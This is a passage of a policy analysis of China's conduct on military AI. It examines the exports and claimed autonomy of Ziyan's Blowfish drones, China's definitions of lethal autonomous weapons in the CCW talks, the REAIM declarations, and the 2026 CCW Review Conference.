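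In *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, Kayser (2021) surveyed ten weapons for Stop Killer Robots, a campaign that would have had good reason to publicise a confirmed sale. The entry on the Blowfish mentions a reported order by the Chinese military in 2020, during tensions with India, but no delivery to the UAE.

SIPRI's data helps less than one would expect. The 40 Chinese drones that Alden and colleagues attributed to the UAE in 2020 were all Wing Loongs. An earlier version of *Sources and methods* shows that SIPRI's rules then covered drones from 20 kilograms, so the A2 was heavy enough to qualify. But SIPRI lists a deal only after verifying an order or delivery, and it could easily miss a handful of small helicopters. Alden and colleagues also focused mainly on state-owned manufacturers. SIPRI's threshold is now 150 kilograms, so its data would not include a Blowfish sale today even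 if both governments announced it.

I suspect the UAE did buy something from Ziyan. It was buying other Chinese drones, and a salesperson would be taking a risk by inventing a government customer in front of the international press. The claim that the drones are autonomous is more doubtful.

### From flying alone to choosing a target

A drone can do much on its own without deciding whom to attack. The table lists the levels of autonomy, from a drone that a person flies to one that finds its own targets.

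| What the drone does by itself | What a person still does | Evidence for the Blowfish |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps itself steady in the air | Flies it, picks the target and fires | A 2018 press description of an armed Ziyan helicopter |
| Takes off, follows a route, avoids collisions and lands | Picks the target and fires | Ziyan's advertising for several models |
| Recognises and tracks objects | Decides which of them to attack | Ziyan's claim, which Kayser reports |
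| Carries out the attack | Assigns the target and orders the attack | Ziyan's statement of May 2019 |
| Finds, selects and attacks a target | Sets the area and the kind of target beforehand | None |

The press description came from Army Recognition, a trade site that saw the helicopter at a Paris arms fair and called it "remotely-controlled".

*Chinese helicopter drones capable of intelligent swarm attacks* (Global Times, 2019) contains Ziyan's fullest account of an attack. An operator pushes one button, and up to ten drones take off, avoid one another and fly to "their designated target". They engage it autonomously "once they receive an order to attack". In this account, a person assigns the target and gives the order, while the software handles the flying and coordination. Kayser also interpreted the system as engaging automatically only after a human operator approves the attack.

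Much of what Ziyan advertised later also concerns flight. According to Army Recognition, A3 drones can hold a swarm formation when they lose the signal from the ground, and can land on a moving base. These abilities are useful in war, especially against an enemy who jams radio links, but they don't involve choosing a target.

Even the website's "targeted precision strikes" need not mean that the A2 selects its own targets. A drone that flies to coordinates entered by a person and drops a bomb there carries out a precision strike autonomously in roughly the same sense as a cruise missile. Kayser warned that some companies use "autonomy" to make a product sound innovative, while others play it down because they are mindful of the public debate.

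*Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (Barrie, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) defines a lethal autonomous weapon more strictly than the last row of the table does. Once a commander has sent it out, the weapon must locate and categorise legitimate targets without help, and it must be able to call off an attack that would kill too many civilians. Nobody has shown that a Blowfish can do this. A cruder weapon might worry civilians more, because it would attack without making these judgments.

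Going from the fourth row to the last may take little engineering work. If the Blowfish can recognise vehicles and people, as Ziyan claims, and can attack on command, a programmer might only need to remove the need for a command. The drone would then pick targets by itself, though probably badly. No outside body has published a test of the recognition software, so there is little evidence for or against Ziyan's claim.

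### Ziyan and Chinese export controls since 2019

Ziyan was still seeking business in the Gulf in February 2026, when it announced a ten-year partnership with AxisNova Technology at an exhibition in Abu Dhabi. AxisNova, a UAE company, will run technical support, after-sales service and operations for the Blowfish series across the Middle East. *ZIYAN Secures 10-Year Strategic Partnership for Middle East Operations* (Hannam, 2026) describes this as a move away from simple sales. The partnership makes it more likely that Ziyan had already sold the Blowfish to someone in the region, but the announcement doesn't name any armed force as a customer. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Blowfish A4 Unmanned Helicopter* describes the current model, the A4, as available for surveillance, mapping and cargo.

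Drone projects announced in the Gulf can also fail to go ahead. Alden and colleagues described a factory in Saudi Arabia as already producing the CH-4, but six years later IISS concluded that the factory, planned in 2017, had apparently never materialised.

Beijing has meanwhile tightened some of its controls. In July 2024 the Ministry of Commerce prohibited the export of civilian drones for military use, according to Madhavan. Sales of purpose-built armed drones continued, and Saudi Arabia ordered a new Wing Loong model the same year. No treaty requires China to stop these sales, and SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* confirms that no binding agreement deals specifically with armed drones.

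China has used its control over drone parts for political ends. RUSI (2025), a study from a British defence institute, found that the Chinese state withheld batteries from the American drone maker Skydio in December 2024 and directed production towards Russia and away from Ukraine. These controls show that Beijing can restrict the trade when it wants to, but they are weak evidence of restraint because they hurt China's rivals and helped a partner.

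### What the exports say about intent

The strongest inference from China's export of hundreds of armed drones is that it passed up a chance to send a costly signal. A government that badly wanted to slow the spread of these weapons could have refused to sell them, and the lost business would have given foreigners some reason to believe it was sincere.

But China would have achieved little if it alone had stopped selling armed drones. Turkey's rise as a supplier suggests that most of the buyers would have gone elsewhere, so China would have lost money and influence while the number of armed drones in the Middle East stayed much the same. A government that fears an arms race can still reason this way. The CH-4 and the Wing Loong are also not the weapons that worried Allen's sources most. Selling remotely piloted aircraft is compatible with wanting limits on machines that choose their own targets.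 Selling the Blowfish would contradict that wish only if the drone did what the most alarming reading of the advertisement implies.

Commercial motives explain much, but not all, of this trade. Arms exports reportedly matter to the profitability of China's defence companies. Alden and colleagues found that drone deals also helped Beijing build diplomatic ties, and China could pursue either goal without planning for war.

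Ziyan is privately owned, but Chinese arms exports need official approval, and Madhavan pointed out that most private Chinese aerospace companies have ties to the party-state or the military. Army Recognition described an earlier Blowfish as a product of CATIC, a state-owned aviation exporter. Officials therefore probably knew that Ziyan was offering armed drones abroad, and could have stopped it. That does not mean they directed the company's product line or approved the wording on its website. Madhavan identifies the Ministry of Commerce as the regulator, so a diplomat who wanted limits on autonomous weapons may have had no part in the decision. This fits the explanation that Chinese institutions have different aims.

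The exports are weakest as evidence of whether China plans to attack anyone, because the buyers choose the targets. Iraq, for example, used its CH-4s against the Islamic State, which the United States was also bombing. Zeng Yi's forecast of battlefields without people may have reflected what Chinese arms makers hoped to sell, but the aircraft they were delivering were flown by crews on the ground.

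Steve Tsang, a China specialist in London, told AFP that selling drones to countries at war should help Chinese manufacturers improve their designs, because the aircraft "get tested in a real combat environment". The PLA, which has little combat data of its own, could benefit from that experience. Still, the reported Chinese military order for the Blowfish in 2020 would be better evidence of what the PLA wants than any sale to Abu Dhabi, though it would need the same checking.

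## What China has accepted and refused in talks on military AI

A government that fears an arms race should be willing to accept some limits on its own weapons, including a few that require it to give up something useful. China's main opportunity to accept such limits has been in Geneva, where members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) discuss lethal autonomous weapons. They decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

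### The definition of April 2018

In December 2016 China supported a binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, modelled on the CCW's protocol against blinding lasers. Its April 2018 position paper omitted that support, as Kania (2018) pointed out in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. On the same day the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

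China's paper also gave five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. The table applies them to an imaginary drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself but whose operator can recall it.

| Characteristic | What it means | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries the means to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | Doubtful, since the operator could intervene |
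| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenario or target | No, if it attacks only tanks |
| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and outgrows human expectations | No, if its software is fixed |

A weapon must have all five to count, so the recall button exempts the drone even if the operator never presses it and the software picks every target. Kania reached the same conclusion about any system with a fail-safe for shutting it down.

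Almost every weapon an army might buy would escape such a ban, because the last three characteristics are closer to faults than to features. A general has little use for a machine that he can't stop and that attacks his own troops as readily as the enemy's. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. A ban on all weapons that are both lethal and autonomous would have had much more effect, since armies do want weapons that can finish a task without help.

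Kania found a far broader definition in a 2011 PLA dictionary. It covers any weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically, which fits the imaginary drone well. So the PLA had a workable description of the weapons that worry other governments years before China's diplomats proposed a definition that excludes them.

China could reply that machines nobody can stop may soon be possible, and that states find it easier to give up a weapon before they depend on it. That is a reasonable argument for a ban, but it gives little reason to treat the ban as a sacrifice by China. Kania thought the PLA was unlikely to release fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield, because its command culture depends on central control.

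Allen had already cited the position paper as a sign of insincerity, and he returned to it in *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, a 2022 essay for CSIS, the Washington think tank he had joined. He wrote that China would ban the use of autonomous weapons but not their development, and asked why Chinese companies were exporting weapons that they advertised as autonomous and lethal. He is right about development, but his point about exports depends on advertisements like Ziyan's for the Blowfish A2. A drone that waits for an operator's order is well outside China's definition of an autonomous weapon anyway, so China can sell it without breaking its word, which is a reason to object to the definition.

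### "Unacceptable" and "acceptable" weapons

China revised its proposal in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (August 2022), which divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. The unacceptable weapons have the same five characteristics as in China's 2018 definition, and China suggested a legal instrument against weapons with all five. The ban would therefore cover no more weapons than the 2018 definition did.

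The new paper might restrict those few weapons more tightly, because it proposed to prohibit the weapons themselves, whereas in 2018 the delegation had spoken only of banning their use. The model was again the blinding-laser protocol, which bans the use and transfer of the lasers but not their development. A similar protocol for autonomous weapons would add a ban on exports but still let states develop them.

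China's conditions for an acceptable weapon are more promising. The weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always stay under human control, humans must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the laws of war. If these conditions were binding, they would rule out some weapons that armies might want, but China left each country to decide on its own measures.

Some weapons also fit neither category. One example would be a missile that searches for warships by itself, attacks nothing else and cannot be called back. It would not count as unacceptable, because it isn't indiscriminate, but it would not count as acceptable either, because nobody could suspend it. States could close this gap by prohibiting every weapon that fails the conditions for acceptability, but China has not proposed this. Gerald Mako found in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute,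 2026) that, through the Geneva sessions of 2025, China still required a weapon to have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable.

### Two requests from the Pentagon

The main news in Allen's 2022 essay was that while he worked at the Pentagon, it twice asked the PLA to discuss the risks of military AI, and both times the PLA refused to allow the topic on the agenda. The requests and refusals were unclassified, but the US government had not made them public.

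These refusals are better evidence of China's intent than anything in the position papers, because the Pentagon was asking only for a conversation about accidents. That would not have required China to give up a weapon or admit an inspector, and it would have dealt with the unintended escalation that Chinese officials had told Allen they feared. Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel, argued in The New York Times in 2020 that China and the United States would need rules on AI.

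The account comes from one side. Allen gave no dates, did not say exactly what the Pentagon proposed, and reported no reason from the PLA. Since the dispute was about an agenda, the two militaries were apparently willing to discuss other subjects, so a general freeze in relations is a less likely explanation.

Allen had become much less patient since 2019, when he accepted that China's worries might be sincere. He now argued that China got the reputation of a country that calls for dialogue "without any of the costs of substantively participating". He complained that people who did not know about the refusals, including the Oxford AI researcher Michael Wooldridge, had praised the calls. But he directed this charge more at the PLA than at the people who had confided in him. He still thought talks were worth pursuing, and he wrote that Chinese scholars might try to persuade the PLA and fail.

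The PLA may have had a defensible reason to refuse. A weaker military that describes its testing honestly may show a stronger rival where its systems fail, and the rival can exploit those weaknesses long before the two sides agree on anything. China applies similar reasoning to nuclear weapons. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the State Council Information Office argued that openness must take account of each country's security, and that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most in practice. However, intentions are the hardest thing for a rival to check.

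According to Allen, a simpler motive was that the PLA could learn from the United States without telling it anything in return, because the United States was already publishing a great deal about how it tested and governed military AI.

### Three summits and one signature

China has also had several chances to sign non-binding declarations. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, and each summit has ended with one.

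| Summit | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

This record follows *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore institute RSIS. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dawn, implies that China also stayed out in 2023. That appears to be a mistake. *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, a Reuters report from The Hague carried by the South China Morning Post, lists China among the 2023 signatories, as does Lee's Reuters report on the Seoul summit, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*.

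China endorsed neither the Seoul text nor the later one from A Coruña. The Seoul text called for human control over all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, according to Fortune (2024). The A Coruña text had no such clause, so an objection to that clause would not explain both refusals. It contained 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. States would share information about their oversight only where national security allowed. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed at the summit, and the list in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45.

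The refusals weaken the view that China talks about restraint only to look good. A government interested only in its image should have signed all three texts, because signing would have improved that image with almost no downside. Chinese officials seem either to have thought that even a voluntary text could constrain them later or to have objected to the forum that produced it. When China did sign, in 2023, it also recommended working through the UN.

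After the summit in Coruña, Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, gave two explanations for China's decision not to join the declaration on military AI. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises his article in English. Jin argued that the principles were vague and could entrench Western dominance by holding back countries that had started later. The State Council's white paper contains a similar complaint about "exclusive rules" made by blocs of countries. Jin also wrote that China was catching up quickly in military AI and needed room to develop and deploy it. He added that nobody could easily verify compliance, so each side feared that the other would cheat, which he called a prisoner's dilemma.

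Jin does not speak for the PLA, and his reasons have different implications. If the two sides found a way to check each other, the fear of cheating would disappear, but the wish for room to catch up would remain at least until China had caught up. Distrust of Western rules is plausible, but it can't explain why the PLA turned down a private conversation in which the Pentagon wasn't asking it to sign anything.

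### What China has accepted

Unofficial contacts have gone better. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy run a Track II dialogue, in which scholars and former officials discuss AI and international security. Fu Ying, whose 2018 speech Allen quoted, was the centre's founding chair. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's institute for disarmament research, highlighted the dialogue when discussing good practice in building confidence over military AI. Beijing could have stopped Chinese participants from attending, so their presence suggests that it sees some value in the talks, perhaps partly because they don't commit the PLA to anything.

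China's most important concession came from Xi Jinping, who, unlike the Foreign Ministry, can commit the PLA. When he met President Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024, the two leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had declined to endorse a text with a similar provision in Seoul two months earlier.

China probably gave up little by making this concession. Its white paper describes nuclear command as highly centralised, with units acting strictly on the orders of the Central Military Commission, and a leadership that insists on such control has no wish to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The statement also included no way to verify compliance. It is therefore weak evidence that China would give up something it wanted, though it could still make an accident less likely. Neither country has shown much interest in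 going further at the UN. In 2025, according to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state either voted against a General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear risks or abstained.

In its white paper, published a year after Lima, China called for human control of all relevant weapons systems and an international framework on military AI, and promised that it "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". This promise came from the State Council, whereas the warning about such races that Allen found in 2018 was in a think-tank paper. But in the same sentence as the promise, China says it is developing its military AI in line with global trends and its own security needs, which any state in a security dilemma could truthfully say.

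The white paper also mentions that China joined the Arms Trade Treaty in July 2020. The binding treaty requires governments to assess whether weapons they export could be used in serious violations of the laws of war. It leaves the assessment to the exporting government and does not prohibit armed drones. By joining, China showed that it will accept legal obligations on arms when they leave it enough discretion.

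### The Review Conference of November 2026

China went into 2026 in favour of an eventual treaty on autonomous weapons. In October 2025 it told a UN committee that it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". According to the *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states should first reach consensus on which weapons they are discussing and what the rules should cover.

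These are the hardest questions a negotiation would have to settle. By requiring answers before negotiations start, China can support a treaty for years without having to negotiate one. It also wants the discussion to stay in the CCW, where a single objection prevents consensus. In a *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW's November meeting, China called for substantive progress "as soon as possible" and for adherence to consensus, although the need for consensus has often prevented progress.

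That same month, in a UN General Assembly committee where no state has a veto, 156 states backed a resolution urging the Geneva group to finish the elements of an instrument before the CCW's Review Conference. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained, as Mako reported. China could have supported faster work at little risk, since the resolution was not binding, and it would have sided with most of the developing countries it says it wants to represent.

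The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, negotiators then replaced the protocol with an "instrument" containing binding and non-binding elements. In the early hours of Saturday 21 November, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was also removed.

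The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that they have two years to suggest rules, which could be optional. Løvold blamed Russia and the United States for the result and did not mention China. This omission is consistent with China's support for a treaty, but also with China staying quiet while others blocked one.

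China would have risked little by supporting a treaty in any case. Suppose a treaty would make the PLA lose 100 points of military advantage, but has only a one-in-fifty chance of adoption while Russia and the United States oppose it. The expected loss from backing it is then 2 points. If backing it earns 5 points of goodwill, China should do so even if it dreads the treaty's adoption. If the chance of adoption rose to one in two, the expected loss would be 50 points, and the goodwill would no longer justify China's support.

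China's definition makes a ban even easier for it to support, because a treaty that banned only weapons with all five characteristics would take almost nothing from the PLA. Which weapons China would let a treaty cover is therefore better evidence of whether it would accept a real limit than its support for a treaty. During the next two years, China could drop the requirement that a banned weapon be indiscriminate, or agree to prohibit any weapon that humans cannot suspend. Either change might require the PLA to give up something it wants, and China could propose it without waiting for Russia or the United States.
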